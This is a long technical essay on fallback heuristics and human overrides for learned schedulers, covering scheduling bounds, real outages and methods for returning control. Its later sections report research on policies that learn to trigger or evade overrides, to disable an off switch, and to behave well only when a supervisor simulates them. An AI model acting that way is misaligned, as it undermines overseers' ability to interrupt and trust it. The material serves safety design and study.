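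A scheduler that knew the job lengths would minimize total completion time by running the shortest job first. Without that knowledge, the best deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) is round-robin, which shares the machine equally among all unfinished jobs. Its total completion time is never more than twice the optimum. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives the exact limit for n jobs as 2 − 2/(n + 1) times the optimum.

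The consistency of a method that uses predictions is the highest possible ratio of its total to the optimum when the predictions are right. Its robustness is the highest possible ratio with any predictions, right or wrong. Lower is better for both. Running the job with the shortest predicted length first has a consistency of 1, but its robustness has no upper limit. Equal sharing ignores predictions, so its consistency and robustness are the same, at 2.

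Kumar and colleagues combine the two. Their method gives a share λ of the machine's time to the unfinished job with the shortest predicted length, and divides the remaining 1 − λ equally among all unfinished jobs. They prove that

consistency ≤ 1/λ and robustness ≤ 2/(1 − λ)

The proof treats the method as two schedulers running side by side, one following the predicted order at a fraction λ of full speed and the other sharing time equally among jobs at a fraction 1 − λ. Running the predicted order at the lower speed multiplies every completion time by 1/λ. Equal sharing leaves it less work to do, which never increases its total completion time. With correct predictions, the combined total is therefore at most 1/λ times the optimum. Equal sharing at full speed has a total of at most 2 times the optimum, so by the same argument the combined total is also at most 2/(1 − λ) times the optimum,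 even when the predictions are wrong.

The first bound can be tightened to (1 + λ)/(2λ). When the predictions are right, the only loss comes from working on longer jobs while a shorter one is unfinished. The shortest unfinished job gets at least a share λ of the machine, so a job of length x is the shortest one left for at most x/λ. In that time, the equal-sharing part uses at most (1 − λ)x/λ of machine time. This work delays only the jobs due to finish before the one receiving it, which are on average about half of those waiting. Summed over all jobs, the loss is at most (1 − λ)/(2λ) times the optimum. With λ = ½, the consistency is 1.5 and the robustness is 4.

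For example, a scheduler might have nine one-minute jobs and one 100-minute job. In the bad case, the model predicts that the long job is the shortest.

| Method | Total completion time, correct predictions | Total completion time, bad prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted job first | 154 minutes | 1,045 minutes |
| Equal sharing | 199 minutes | 199 minutes |
| Half and half (λ = ½) | 169 minutes | 289 minutes |

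The mixture gets two thirds of the possible benefit over equal sharing when the predictions are right. When they are badly wrong, it takes less than twice the optimum of 154 minutes, while following the predictions takes almost seven times as long.

When predictions are only somewhat wrong, the limit on the ratio grows with the error. If η is the sum of the errors in the predicted lengths, measured in units no longer than the shortest job, the ratio is at most (1/λ)(1 + 2η/n). In simulations by Kumar and colleagues of 50 jobs with lengths from 1 to 22,352, the half-and-half mixture did no worse than equal sharing, even with very large errors.

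### Better trade-offs, and brittle ones

Giving the fallback a fixed share of processing time is a wasteful way to protect against bad predictions. To guarantee a robustness of 3, Kumar and colleagues' method needs λ = ⅓, which gives a consistency of 2. Equal sharing guarantees a ratio of 2 without any predictions.

Two papers from October 2026 do much better. Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, found the best consistency that any deterministic method can achieve for a given robustness R above 2:

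c(R) = R × (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2)))

For R = 3, this gives 1.16. *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2026) comes close to the same limit with a different method and also gives bounds for each number of jobs.

| Method | Consistency at robustness 3 | Robustness if consistency is 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 2 | 102 |
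| Best method before October 2026 | 1.5 | 101 |
| Li and colleagues | About 1.19 for 100 jobs | At most 10.6 |
| Benomar and Perchet | 1.16 | About 10.2 |

Wei and Zhang had shown that a consistency of 1.01 requires a robustness of at least about 7, so for six years nobody knew where the true limit lay between 7 and 101.

Benomar and Perchet's method continually adjusts how much time it spends guarding against a wrong prediction. It tracks the ratio of the cost so far to the lowest possible cost if all the unfinished jobs ended right then. While the ratio is below R, the method runs only the job that the prediction puts first. When the ratio reaches R, it gives the other jobs just enough time to keep the ratio at R. Any deterministic method with robustness R must keep the ratio from exceeding R, because the unfinished jobs might really be about to end. This resembles the Simplex architecture,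 which leaves the complex controller in charge as long as recovery remains possible.

The method uses only the predicted order of the jobs, which helps in practice because ranking jobs is usually easier than predicting how long each one takes. Exact lengths would not improve the best deterministic guarantee, although Benomar and Perchet show that a randomized method can use them to do better.

A fallback that triggers on any prediction error discards predictions that are slightly wrong but still useful. Li and colleagues' basic method returns to equal sharing at the first wrong prediction. In Benomar and Perchet's simulations with 100 jobs, even slight noise in the predicted lengths made it behave exactly like equal sharing. Li and colleagues also describe a version that tolerates small errors but is slightly less robust. Lindermayr and Megow (2022), in *Permutation Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant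 Scheduling*, found the same weakness in two older methods that switch to equal sharing when they detect an error. In a test where predictions came from past examples, neither method improved on equal sharing, while one that mixed equal sharing with the prediction-based rule throughout did so after a single example.

In the simulations, Benomar and Perchet's method came within 3% to 9% of the optimum when predictions were accurate, and it still did much better than equal sharing when errors were moderate. It did worse than Li and colleagues' method when job lengths varied enormously and the predictions were nearly worthless, because it had used more of the permitted loss to follow the predictions.

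These guarantees cover one machine and a fixed set of jobs, with no overhead for interrupting a job. They are relative to the optimal schedule, so they don't ensure that any job meets its deadline or that a queue stays short when work keeps arriving. Benomar and Perchet expect their method to extend to jobs that arrive later and to several machines, but have not proved it.

### The case against fallbacks

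Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, a 2019 essay by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks in services that run on many machines. Gabrielson distinguishes fallback, which uses a different method to get the same result, from failover, which repeats the operation on another copy of the system.

The essay's main example is a failure of Amazon's shopping website around 2001. The site had begun to show delivery times for every product. The times came from a database that could not handle all the traffic, so each web server kept recent answers in a cache. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database. The database locked up, and the whole site went down because the web servers were all waiting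 for it. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped too, worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no delivery times.

Gabrielson draws five objections from cases like this:

- Engineers can't easily test a fallback, because the failures that call for it involve many machines and are hard to reproduce.
- The fallback may fail too.
- It often makes a failure larger or longer.
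- It is usually worse than the main method in some way, or the service would use it all the time, and a moment when something has already broken is a bad time to accept that.
- Its bugs can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works.

Gabrielson would rather make the main method more reliable, or return an error and let the caller try again. Gabrielson also suggests sending data out before anyone needs it. For example, Amazon's cloud servers receive security credentials that remain valid for many hours, so they keep working if the service that issues the credentials breaks down. A scheduler that reuses its last valid plan gets the same protection.

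The essay relies on one well-described failure and Amazon's general experience. It doesn't count how often fallbacks helped, and people rarely write up fallbacks that work. Two of its arguments are also weaker for learned schedulers. Making the main method more reliable only helps so much, because a model can run perfectly and still make bad decisions. The heuristic is more predictable than the model but produces slower service, which is a good reason not to use it all the time. The objections about testing, hidden bugs and overload still apply in full.

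### Keeping the fallback in use

If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends running it in production as often as possible. The service can run both methods continuously and choose at random between their answers, so that engineers soon notice if either stops working. Gabrielson calls this arrangement failover rather than fallback. The mixtures of Kumar and colleagues are similar because they always give part of the machine to equal sharing.

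In the timeout example above, the fallback handles 1 to 10 of every 1,000 decisions, so a bug in its code would soon appear. But such light use reveals little about its capacity, because the learned policy still makes nearly all the decisions and keeps the queues short.

A better test gives the heuristic its own share of the requests and servers, for example 5% of each, so that those servers carry a normal load under the heuristic alone. The drawback is that one request in 20 gets the heuristic's slower service.

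Even this test can miss a shared bottleneck. If Amazon's database could have handled a fifth of the website's traffic, a trial in which 5% of the web servers skipped their caches would have gone smoothly, and only a trial with all the servers would have revealed the overload. Operators also need to hand the entire load to the fallback from time to time, first in quiet hours and then in busier ones, with the learned policy ready to take back control.

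A scheduler can also avoid needing a separate fallback if the model sets only the weights of an existing heuristic. Asenov and colleagues tuned a cluster scheduler that, like Kubernetes, rules out some machines and then scores the rest. Its eight scoring functions consider, for example, how busy a machine is and how long it would take to download the necessary data. If the model fails, the scheduler can keep the last weights or switch to fixed ones, and either way it runs the same code as before. Whatever the weights, it won't choose a machine that it has already ruled out.

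Weights can still do harm, for instance by crowding work onto a few machines, so the system should limit how far and how fast they change. Some of the benefit may also disappear in unfamiliar conditions. The 33% improvement mentioned at the beginning came from simulated clusters similar to those in training, and it fell to 20% in new kinds of clusters with different workloads. Both figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the method tried the fixed weights and four other settings, and Asenov and colleagues counted only the best of the five. The method therefore could not score below the fixed weights, but a real cluster would have to run jobs under the poor settings too.

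This design addresses Gabrielson's complaint about rarely used code, but the fallback is not independent. If the scoring functions contain a bug or receive wrong data, the scheduler will make bad decisions whatever the weights are.

### London's ambulances in 1992

Official inquiries have examined two large failures in which the fallback was decisive, one in ambulance dispatch and one in air traffic management. Both systems were conventional software, so the failures provide evidence about fallbacks but not about the reliability of trained models.

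In 1992 the London Ambulance Service introduced a computer system that tracked its vehicles and proposed which one to send. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how staff at first used it with a paper backup. The computer printed the details of each call, and staff corrected vehicle records and replaced poor proposals by hand. At 7 am on 26 October, the service removed the paper, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the vehicles the computer proposed.

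The system needed almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and what it was doing, but it didn't get it. There were radio blind spots, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. As calls increased during the day, errors accumulated faster than staff could correct them. The computer sent two ambulances to the same incident, or sent one that was not the closest. With fewer vehicles apparently free, it searched further afield, which took longer. Error messages filled the screens and slowed the system further. People who were still waiting called again, and at the worst point callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer. Yet the service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October.

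The inquiry found that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on those days. It did what its designers had intended, so a watchdog that detects crashes would not have raised an alarm. The control room did not go back to working partly on paper until the afternoon of 27 October, more than a day after the launch.

This fallback worked reasonably well for a week. The staff had used it until the launch, so they knew it, and the service added more people to answer calls. It also avoided the faulty data because staff contacted the station nearest the incident to find the best vehicle. A heuristic that is simpler than the model it replaces can still depend on the input that has failed. An automatic closest-ambulance rule, for example, would have used the same wrong locations as the main system.

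Shortly after 2 am on 4 November, the computer stopped altogether. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent out. A second server should have taken over, but it didn't. It was meant to be a backup in the planned paperless system, and the inquiry concluded that nobody had tested what would happen if the server failed while the control room was using printers. Staff switched entirely to paper, first listening to the recordings of emergency calls to make sure that none had been lost. There was little disruption because it was a quiet hour.

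### The UK flight-planning failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped both the main and the backup system that process flight plans for UK airspace. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the failure happened because two places on the route had the same code, DVL. The airline's plan included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and a European system had added Deauville in France along with other points on the route.

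The software at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It found Deauville, looked for its code, DVL, in the airline's plan, and matched it to Devil's Lake, which has the same code. The flight now seemed to leave the UK before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and shut down to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also shut down. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

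The backup had its own power supply, data connection and room because its main purpose was to protect against hardware faults, but it ran the same software as the primary system. Similarly, a learned scheduler and its fallback heuristic could fail together if both used the same code to read incoming requests.

The systems also couldn't restart, because the software removed a plan from the front of the queue only after processing it. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the same plan arrived and shut it down again. NATS contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began. The manufacturer's engineers estimate they found a solution within 30 minutes, and automatic processing resumed at 2:27 pm, almost six hours after it stopped.

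In the meantime, staff entered flight data by hand at seven terminals. The difference in capacity was enormous:

| Way of processing | Flight plans an hour |
|---|---|
| Automatic, typical busy period | 700 to 800 |
| Automatic, peak | About 900 |
| Manual | About 60 |

Controllers had stored data for the next four hours, which gave the engineers some time. But flights change their routes, speeds and heights, so the stored data gradually became unreliable. Staff spent most of their effort updating flights already in the air. NATS limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11 am, and had lowered the limit to 30 by 1 pm.

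The manual fallback kept flying safe but could not keep traffic moving. The review found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, which affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. The review recommended that the regulator pay more attention to how much traffic a backup mode can handle when choosing which systems to audit.

NATS calculated that bringing manual processing up to 80% of the automatic system's capacity would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The extra staff would pay for themselves if such a failure happened once every seven to nine years and they prevented all the losses from it. But NATS also argued that manual entry on that scale would introduce too many errors, and the review agreed that the expansion was not justified. The extra staff would normally have little to do, and people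 who rarely practise a task can lose the skill.

Setting the faulty plan aside would have caused much less disruption. NATS argued that stopping was the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The review still concluded that the system should have been able to isolate the plan, and the manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the backup should never have received it. Tests in June 2024 then showed that the original 2018 software would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and continued with the rest, an ability the system lost at some point in five years of updates.

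## When should the learned policy get control back, and what does it learn from losing it?

The condition that ends a fallback has to differ from the one that starts it. A long queue may justify taking control away from the learned policy, but once a heuristic has shortened the queue, the short queue shows only that the heuristic works, and the learned policy may be as bad as before. If the policy is still training, it also learns from losing control. Depending on the training method, it may learn to avoid the fallback, ignore it or trigger it on purpose.

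### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose the fallback heuristic takes over when the longest queue reaches 100 jobs and stops when it drops below 100. The learned policy's poor decisions lengthen the queue by 10 jobs a second, the heuristic shortens it by 40 a second, and the system checks the queue ten times a second. The heuristic runs for a tenth of a second and brings the queue down to 96. The learned policy then brings it back to 100 in four tenths of a second. The system switches between them four times a second, and the queue never drops below 96.

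If the fallback ends only when the queue has fallen to 20, the heuristic runs for 2 seconds and the learned policy for 8, so the system switches every five seconds on average. Engineers call such a gap between thresholds hysteresis. Hysteresis makes switching less frequent but can't stop it, because a policy that is still bad will cause another fallback every ten seconds.

If the release level is too low, the learned policy may never regain control. For example, if normal traffic keeps the longest queue at about 30 even under the heuristic, the queue may never fall to a release level of 20. If the level is too high, the policy may regain control at queue lengths it hasn't trained on. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, describe a loop that starts when a neural network encounters a longer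 queue than any it has trained on. It tends to decide badly, which lengthens the queue and makes the next state even less familiar. In their design, a rule with proven stability takes over at those queue lengths, and they prove that this keeps the average queue finite while the network learns. The release level should therefore lie within the range of queue lengths the policy has trained on.

### Minimum stays, trial running and gradual return

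A minimum stay keeps the system in a mode for a set time after each switch. Suppose the first fallback lasts at least one minute and each later one lasts at least twice as long as the one before. A policy that fails again as soon as it regains control can then cause at most six fallbacks in the first hour. A minimum stay in the learned mode keeps the system from switching to the fallback over a brief dip in performance, but it must not delay a trigger that protects against serious harm.

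During the fallback, the model can keep receiving live inputs while the system logs its decisions without using them. Engineers can check from the log whether the decisions arrive on time and obey the rules, but not how well they would have worked, because the system didn't carry them out. A model that predicts response times is easier to test, since engineers can compare its predictions with the actual times, though only for the servers that the heuristic chose. Testing during the fallback also tends to make the model look better than it is, because the heuristic keeps the queues short and even, and the model may fail only in the uneven queues that its own decisions create.

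The system has to give the model some real work to test its results. It can do this gradually, perhaps giving the model 1% of requests, then 10%, then all of them. Each stage must last long enough to collect evidence. If that takes about 1,000 requests, as for the check on false submits described above, a service that handles 1,000 requests a second needs 100 seconds with a 1% share and 10 seconds with a 10% share. Later stages may need longer, because capacity problems appear only once queues have built up. On a power grid, operators could instead let the policy move each generator's output only slightly from the conventional optimiser's plan, and widen the range later.

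| Reason for the fallback | Evidence that the policy can return |
|---|---|
| Late answers | Answers meet the time limit in trial running, under the current load |
| Illegal decisions | Logged decisions pass the rule check, and engineers have found the cause |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Inputs have stayed within the familiar range for the minimum stay |
| Poor results | The policy does at least as well as the heuristic on a share of real work |

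### Policies that remember the interruption

Some learned policies keep a memory of recent events, and an interruption can disturb it. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that flies to a destination among ten other aircraft. They ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, with and without an interruption, and counted the flights that failed only when interrupted.

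Long interruptions did the most harm. A single two-second interruption made 48% of flights fail in this way, compared with 37% for two of one second each and about 30% for four of half a second each. Three one-second interruptions made only about 35% fail, even though they lasted longer in total. A minimum stay therefore has a drawback if the policy has a memory, because it replaces several short interruptions with a long one.

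Part of the harm came from the drone being in a different place after the interruption. To isolate the effect of memory, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, and collisions still increased. Erasing the memory when the policy regained control made the problem worse, because useful information about the other aircraft was lost too. Training the policy with interruptions and adding an input that showed at each step whether its last command had been replaced reduced collisions after the return from 15% of flights to between 4% and 6%.

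In one set of tests, the override began when another aircraft came within 2 metres and ended when all were more than 3 metres away or after six seconds, whichever came first. Even with these separate thresholds, about 47% of flights failed that would otherwise have succeeded, and the best redesigned policy reduced this to about 24%. The flights were simulated in a simple two-dimensional environment, so the percentages are weak evidence about real aircraft, and weaker still about schedulers. A scheduler that looks only at the current queues also has no memory for an override to disrupt.

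### Who may authorise the return

After an automatic trigger, software can authorise the policy's return if it can measure whether the cause has gone. After a single late answer, the model gets the next decision without needing permission. SOL restarts its actuator automatically once the performance check passes. Linux is stricter, because after the kernel removes a custom scheduler, the default one keeps running until a program outside the kernel loads the custom one again. A sensible compromise is to allow a few automatic returns a day and then require an engineer to find out why the policy keeps failing.

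An operator's override is different because the operator may know something the system doesn't measure. A dispatcher might suspend the model because of a road closure that isn't yet on the map. If the software restored the model as soon as response times looked normal, it would cancel the override without any data on the closure. So only an operator should end an operator's override. The system should record who imposed the override and why, so that the next shift can lift it. It can also send reminders, because a forgotten override leaves the service on its slower heuristic indefinitely.

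In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second model learns when to interrupt a robot's policy, what to do instead and when to return control, with human takeover as a backstop. Such a model might detect problems that fixed thresholds miss, but it can also fail, so a scheduler should return control only when the thresholds are met and the model approves.

### Learning with training wheels

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of a scheduler that keeps learning on a live system while a fallback protects it. The paper compares the fallback to training wheels. The learned policy is a load balancer that picks a server for each request and decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another server. Duplicates shorten the wait when one server is slow, but under heavy load they can overwhelm all the servers.

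The safety condition is that every queue holds fewer than 100 requests. When a queue reaches 100, a fallback takes over and sends each request to the shortest queue, without duplicates. The learned policy gets control back once all the queues are empty. The fallback can eventually empty them as long as requests arrive more slowly than the servers together can process them.

The policy trains to minimise

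Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)Mᵢ + β Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)Fᵢ

where tᵢ is the time of decision i, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 while the fallback is in charge and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the total time that requests spend in the system. The second is the time spent in fallback mode, multiplied by a penalty β. Mao and colleagues set β to 500, so a moment in fallback mode costs as much as having 500 more requests waiting.

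Without the penalty, the policy learns to trigger the fallback. At the start of training it chooses almost at random, and the shortest-queue rule does much better. The policy can then reduce its costs fastest by overloading a server, because the fallback takes over and clears the queues. Training can get stuck there, with a policy that has learned only to trigger the fallback. Blanco and colleagues' scheduler similarly discourages bad outcomes with a heavy training penalty, but that penalty applies to the missed hard deadline itself.

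The experiment simulated ten servers of different speeds and changed the conditions suddenly three times. First the share of small requests rose, then requests arrived twice as often, and finally the servers exchanged speeds. After each change, the old policy soon let a queue grow past 100 requests and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300 requests, and response times stayed below the 100-millisecond target except occasionally early in training. A policy that trained without the fallback failed within the first 1% of the experiment because its queues grew without limit.

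When the fallback starts to trigger repeatedly after a long quiet period, the workload has probably changed, so the training method temporarily makes the policy's choices more random to help it find better ones. The adapted policy's response times were 9.8% shorter than the best fixed heuristic's on the first workload and 11.5% shorter on the third. Mao and colleagues set the rules for this extra randomness by hand and doubt that those rules would suit other systems, partly because random choices can themselves trigger the fallback.

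They also prove a result for the case where entering an unsafe state carries an infinite penalty and the system can never leave that state. If the best policy for the original problem never enters an unsafe state, it is also the best policy for the penalised problem, and the penalty does not reduce its long-run performance.

The experiment doesn't strictly meet this assumption, because requests arrive at random and a large enough burst can push a queue past 100 under any policy. It also differs from the theorem in using a finite penalty and a fallback that returns control. The theorem therefore supports the method but doesn't guarantee the experiment's result. If even a good policy regularly sets off the trigger, the learned policy will become too cautious, so the threshold should be well above the queue lengths that occur in normal bursts.

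### What overridden decisions do to the training data

Retraining is one of the actions in Saxena and colleagues' guardrails, but it can go wrong if the log mixes the policy's decisions with those of a fallback rule or human operator. Suppose the policy proposes slow server A, but the fallback sends the job to fast server B and the job finishes quickly. If the log attributes the quick finish to A, training makes the policy more likely to choose A. If the log records B as the policy's choice, that record is wrong, and many training methods assume that the data show the policy's own choices.

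Mao and colleagues' method must leave out the fallback's decisions, which they note can waste a substantial part of the data. This loss comes at a bad time, because the fallback is most active just after the workload changes. Deleting every episode that contains a fallback would be worse, because it would also remove the mistakes that led to the fallback.

Importance sampling, a standard correction, weights each logged decision by the probability that the policy would have made it, divided by the probability that the fallback would. This fails when the fallback always makes the same choice in a given state. The ratio is undefined for a robot whose movements vary continuously. It can be computed for a scheduler with ten servers, but the data from a shortest-queue rule contain nothing about the other nine choices in that state.

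Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, found a way to use more of the data without this ratio. Their method estimates how to change the policy's parameters θ as

gradient = average of [ R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where the sum covers only the steps at which the policy π itself acted. Each term is the change in θ that makes the chosen action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. R is the total reward of the whole run, including the steps controlled by the fallback. The method therefore never treats a fallback decision as the policy's own, yet an early mistake still counts against the policy if it leads to a costly fallback. The estimate is unbiased because the fallback's choices don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the derivative.

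This requires that the state alone determines who is in control. With a trigger at 100 and a release at 20, a queue of 50 can occur in either mode, so the state must include the current mode. An operator is harder to include, because operators who come to trust a new version of the policy will probably interrupt it less, and then their interventions depend on θ.

SafeExplorer also trains the policy to imitate the fallback, but only in episodes where the fallback succeeded. Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, where the fallback tries to prevent falls. It reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with a standard method that had no fallback. The fallback was unreliable on the robot called Ant, where 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. SafeExplorer still reached the target score in all ten training runs on Ant, while none of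 the five competing methods reached it in any run. Ant fell about 55,000 times under one of those methods, which penalised the policy for needing the fallback, compared with 866 times under SafeExplorer. The penalty may not be the cause, because that method also credited the fallback's results to the policy's own proposals.

When the researchers switched the fallback off after training, the policy for Ant still performed well, but the policy for a four-legged robot called Go1 did worse than with the fallback. The large reductions don't count the falls needed to train the fallback. Counting them lowers the factors to 21, 2 and 2.8. This correction wouldn't apply to a scheduler whose fallback is a hand-written heuristic, since the heuristic needs no training, but nobody has yet shown that SafeExplorer works as well for queues as for robots.

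### Learning from people's corrections

People's corrections are even harder to learn from than a heuristic's. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while and rarely reacted to a single bad action, so the action just before a correction was often not the one at fault. Their corrections were often worse than a well-trained policy's actions, and sometimes followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side.

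Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a bonus to the reward for each corrected step, which makes the policy more likely to explore similar actions. With ordinary training, the bonus would spread back to the steps before the correction and reward the behaviour that made it necessary, much as in Mao and colleagues' system without a penalty. Q-OIL prevents this by using two estimates of future reward. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other ignores it and supplies the value of later states. Q-OIL achieved success rates 10% to 50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

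A method called RLIF takes the opposite approach. According to *UniIntervene++*, it gives the policy a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene, and doesn't assume that the person's corrections are good. Either approach needs a detailed log. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording what triggered each takeover, the proposed and executed actions, the outcome, and what happened after the policy resumed. It also warns that fewer interventions are not an improvement if failures increase.

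### Should the policy avoid being overridden?

Penalties for overrides conflict with an older aim in AI safety. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted a learning system that neither resists interruptions nor seeks them. Their example is a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather it went out.

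They call a policy safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though none will ever happen again. Whether it does depends on how the training method estimates the value of an action. Q-learning updates its estimate towards

r + γ × (value of the best next action)

where r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. It doesn't matter if a person prevents that next action, so Q-learning ignores interruptions, provided that they leave it enough freedom to keep trying every action. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the next action that actually happens, including a forced one, so it learns to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong made Sarsa safe by using an action drawn from its own policy instead. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, as Mao and colleagues' does, can always be made safe.

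*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference to whether a method learns about the policy it is following or about another one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, traced it instead to the quantity that the method maximises. They showed that the earlier explanation fails for the modified Sarsa, which learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions. They tested four methods in two small simulated worlds, one where the agent could disable its off switch and one where it could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made its later actions random.

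| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with its own next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which compare only total rewards | Yes | No |

No method did well in both worlds. A method that ignores a person's override also ignores other reasons why its actions aren't carried out, which in a scheduler could include a faulty connection that sends jobs to the wrong server. SafeExplorer counts the rewards earned during a fallback, so it belongs with the methods that take overrides into account. Its unbiased estimate does not make it safely interruptible.

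Penalising a policy for setting off an automatic fallback is usually harmless, because the trigger measures something that is bad in itself. The simplest way for a load balancer to avoid the fallback is to keep its queues short. An operator's override depends on judgement, so a policy can avoid it without doing better work, for example by steering jobs away from the servers that operators watch most closely. Designers should penalise long queues and missed deadlines directly, not the override itself. RLIF's negative reward could teach a policy to avoid overrides in this way, although the risk may matter little for a robot arm that can't influence how closely people watch it.

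Trial running has a similar problem. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before letting it act, and stopped it if the simulated behaviour exploited a flaw in the reward. Training with evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. The world had only three states, and the agent could tell which one was the simulation. A scheduler could learn to do the same only if its inputs revealed the trial and its training rewarded it for regaining control, so designers should prevent both.

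## When should a person take over instead of a heuristic?

A person should take over only if they have both enough time to take over, decide and carry out the decision, and information or authority that the heuristic lacks. Otherwise the heuristic should act first, and the person can review what it did.

### Time, information and authority

The takeover time ends when the operator is ready to deal with the problem. The operator still has to choose an action and get someone or something to carry it out, and other cases may be waiting. The first condition is therefore

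L > q + h + d + c

where L is the time left, q is the wait while the operator finishes earlier cases, h is the takeover time, d is the time to decide and c is the time to carry out the decision. As with the latency bound for the learned policy, the system should also keep enough time in reserve for the heuristic to act if the operator doesn't answer.

Suppose a dispatcher has three minutes to assign an ambulance to a minor injury. The dispatcher needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and another 20 to choose a vehicle, and the instruction takes 10 seconds to reach the crew. That adds up to 50 seconds, so the dispatcher has plenty of time if no other case is waiting.

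The second condition matters because a person without extra knowledge only adds delay. If dispatchers send the closest ambulance, they make the same choice as the closest-ambulance rule, but later. They can do better when they have information the rule doesn't use, such as that a bridge is shut. London's staff could also do better in 1992 when they asked the nearest station.

Authority is a separate reason to involve a person. A heuristic may be able to choose which district to disconnect from an overloaded grid, but the operating company may want a named person to answer for that choice. If there is no time to ask, people can authorize the decision in advance, for instance by approving the order in which the heuristic may disconnect districts.

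| | The person knows more or has authority the heuristic lacks | The person adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | The person decides, and the heuristic acts if no answer comes | The heuristic decides |
| Too little time | The heuristic acts, and the person reviews the decision | The heuristic decides |

When the heuristic acts before a person reviews the decision, it should favor actions that the person can still reverse, because reviewing an irreversible action can only improve later decisions.

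### How quickly one operator is overloaded

The wait q is easy to overlook because it is zero in a test with a single case. If the dispatcher's 40 seconds of work per case is an average and the system hands over two cases a minute, 80 seconds of work arrives every 60 seconds. That is a load of 133%, so the queue grows without limit. After an hour, 120 cases have arrived and the dispatcher has handled 90. The next case has 30 ahead of it and waits about 20 minutes.

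At one case a minute the load is 67%, which sounds comfortable. But if cases arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few very long ones), the average wait before handling begins is

average wait = handling time × load / (1 − load) = 40 × 0.667 / 0.333 = 80 seconds

The dispatcher is idle a third of the time, yet cases wait, on average, twice as long as they take to handle. Cases sometimes arrive close together, and a long one delays every case behind it. If every case took exactly 40 seconds, the average wait would fall to 40 seconds.

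| Cases a minute | Load | Average wait before handling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 20 seconds |
| 1 | 67% | 80 seconds |
| 1.25 | 83% | 200 seconds |
| 1.4 | 93% | More than 9 minutes |
| 2 | 133% | Grows without limit |

The average time is again a poor guide to whether cases will meet a deadline. At one case a minute, the average case takes 130 seconds (80 waiting, 40 in handling and 10 in sending). That is well inside the three-minute limit, but under the same assumptions about 24% of cases still miss it. Two dispatchers sharing one queue could handle twice as many cases, two a minute, with an average wait of 32 seconds.

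Real handovers are likely to be less evenly spread than this. A broken data feed or a change in workload can trigger handovers for many decisions at once, so operators who can handle the average rate may still be overwhelmed when the model fails.

These figures also determine how selectively a scheduler must hand decisions to a person. For a scheduler that makes 1,000 decisions a second, one case a minute is one decision in 60,000. The timeouts in the earlier example, at 1 to 10 a second, would send a single operator 60 to 600 cases a minute.

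### Learning to defer

Since an operator can take so few cases, the system should choose the ones where a person makes the most difference. In learning to defer, a model is trained to pass on the cases that a person would decide better. The usual objective is to minimise the average of

(1 − r) × loss of the model + r × (loss of the person + k)

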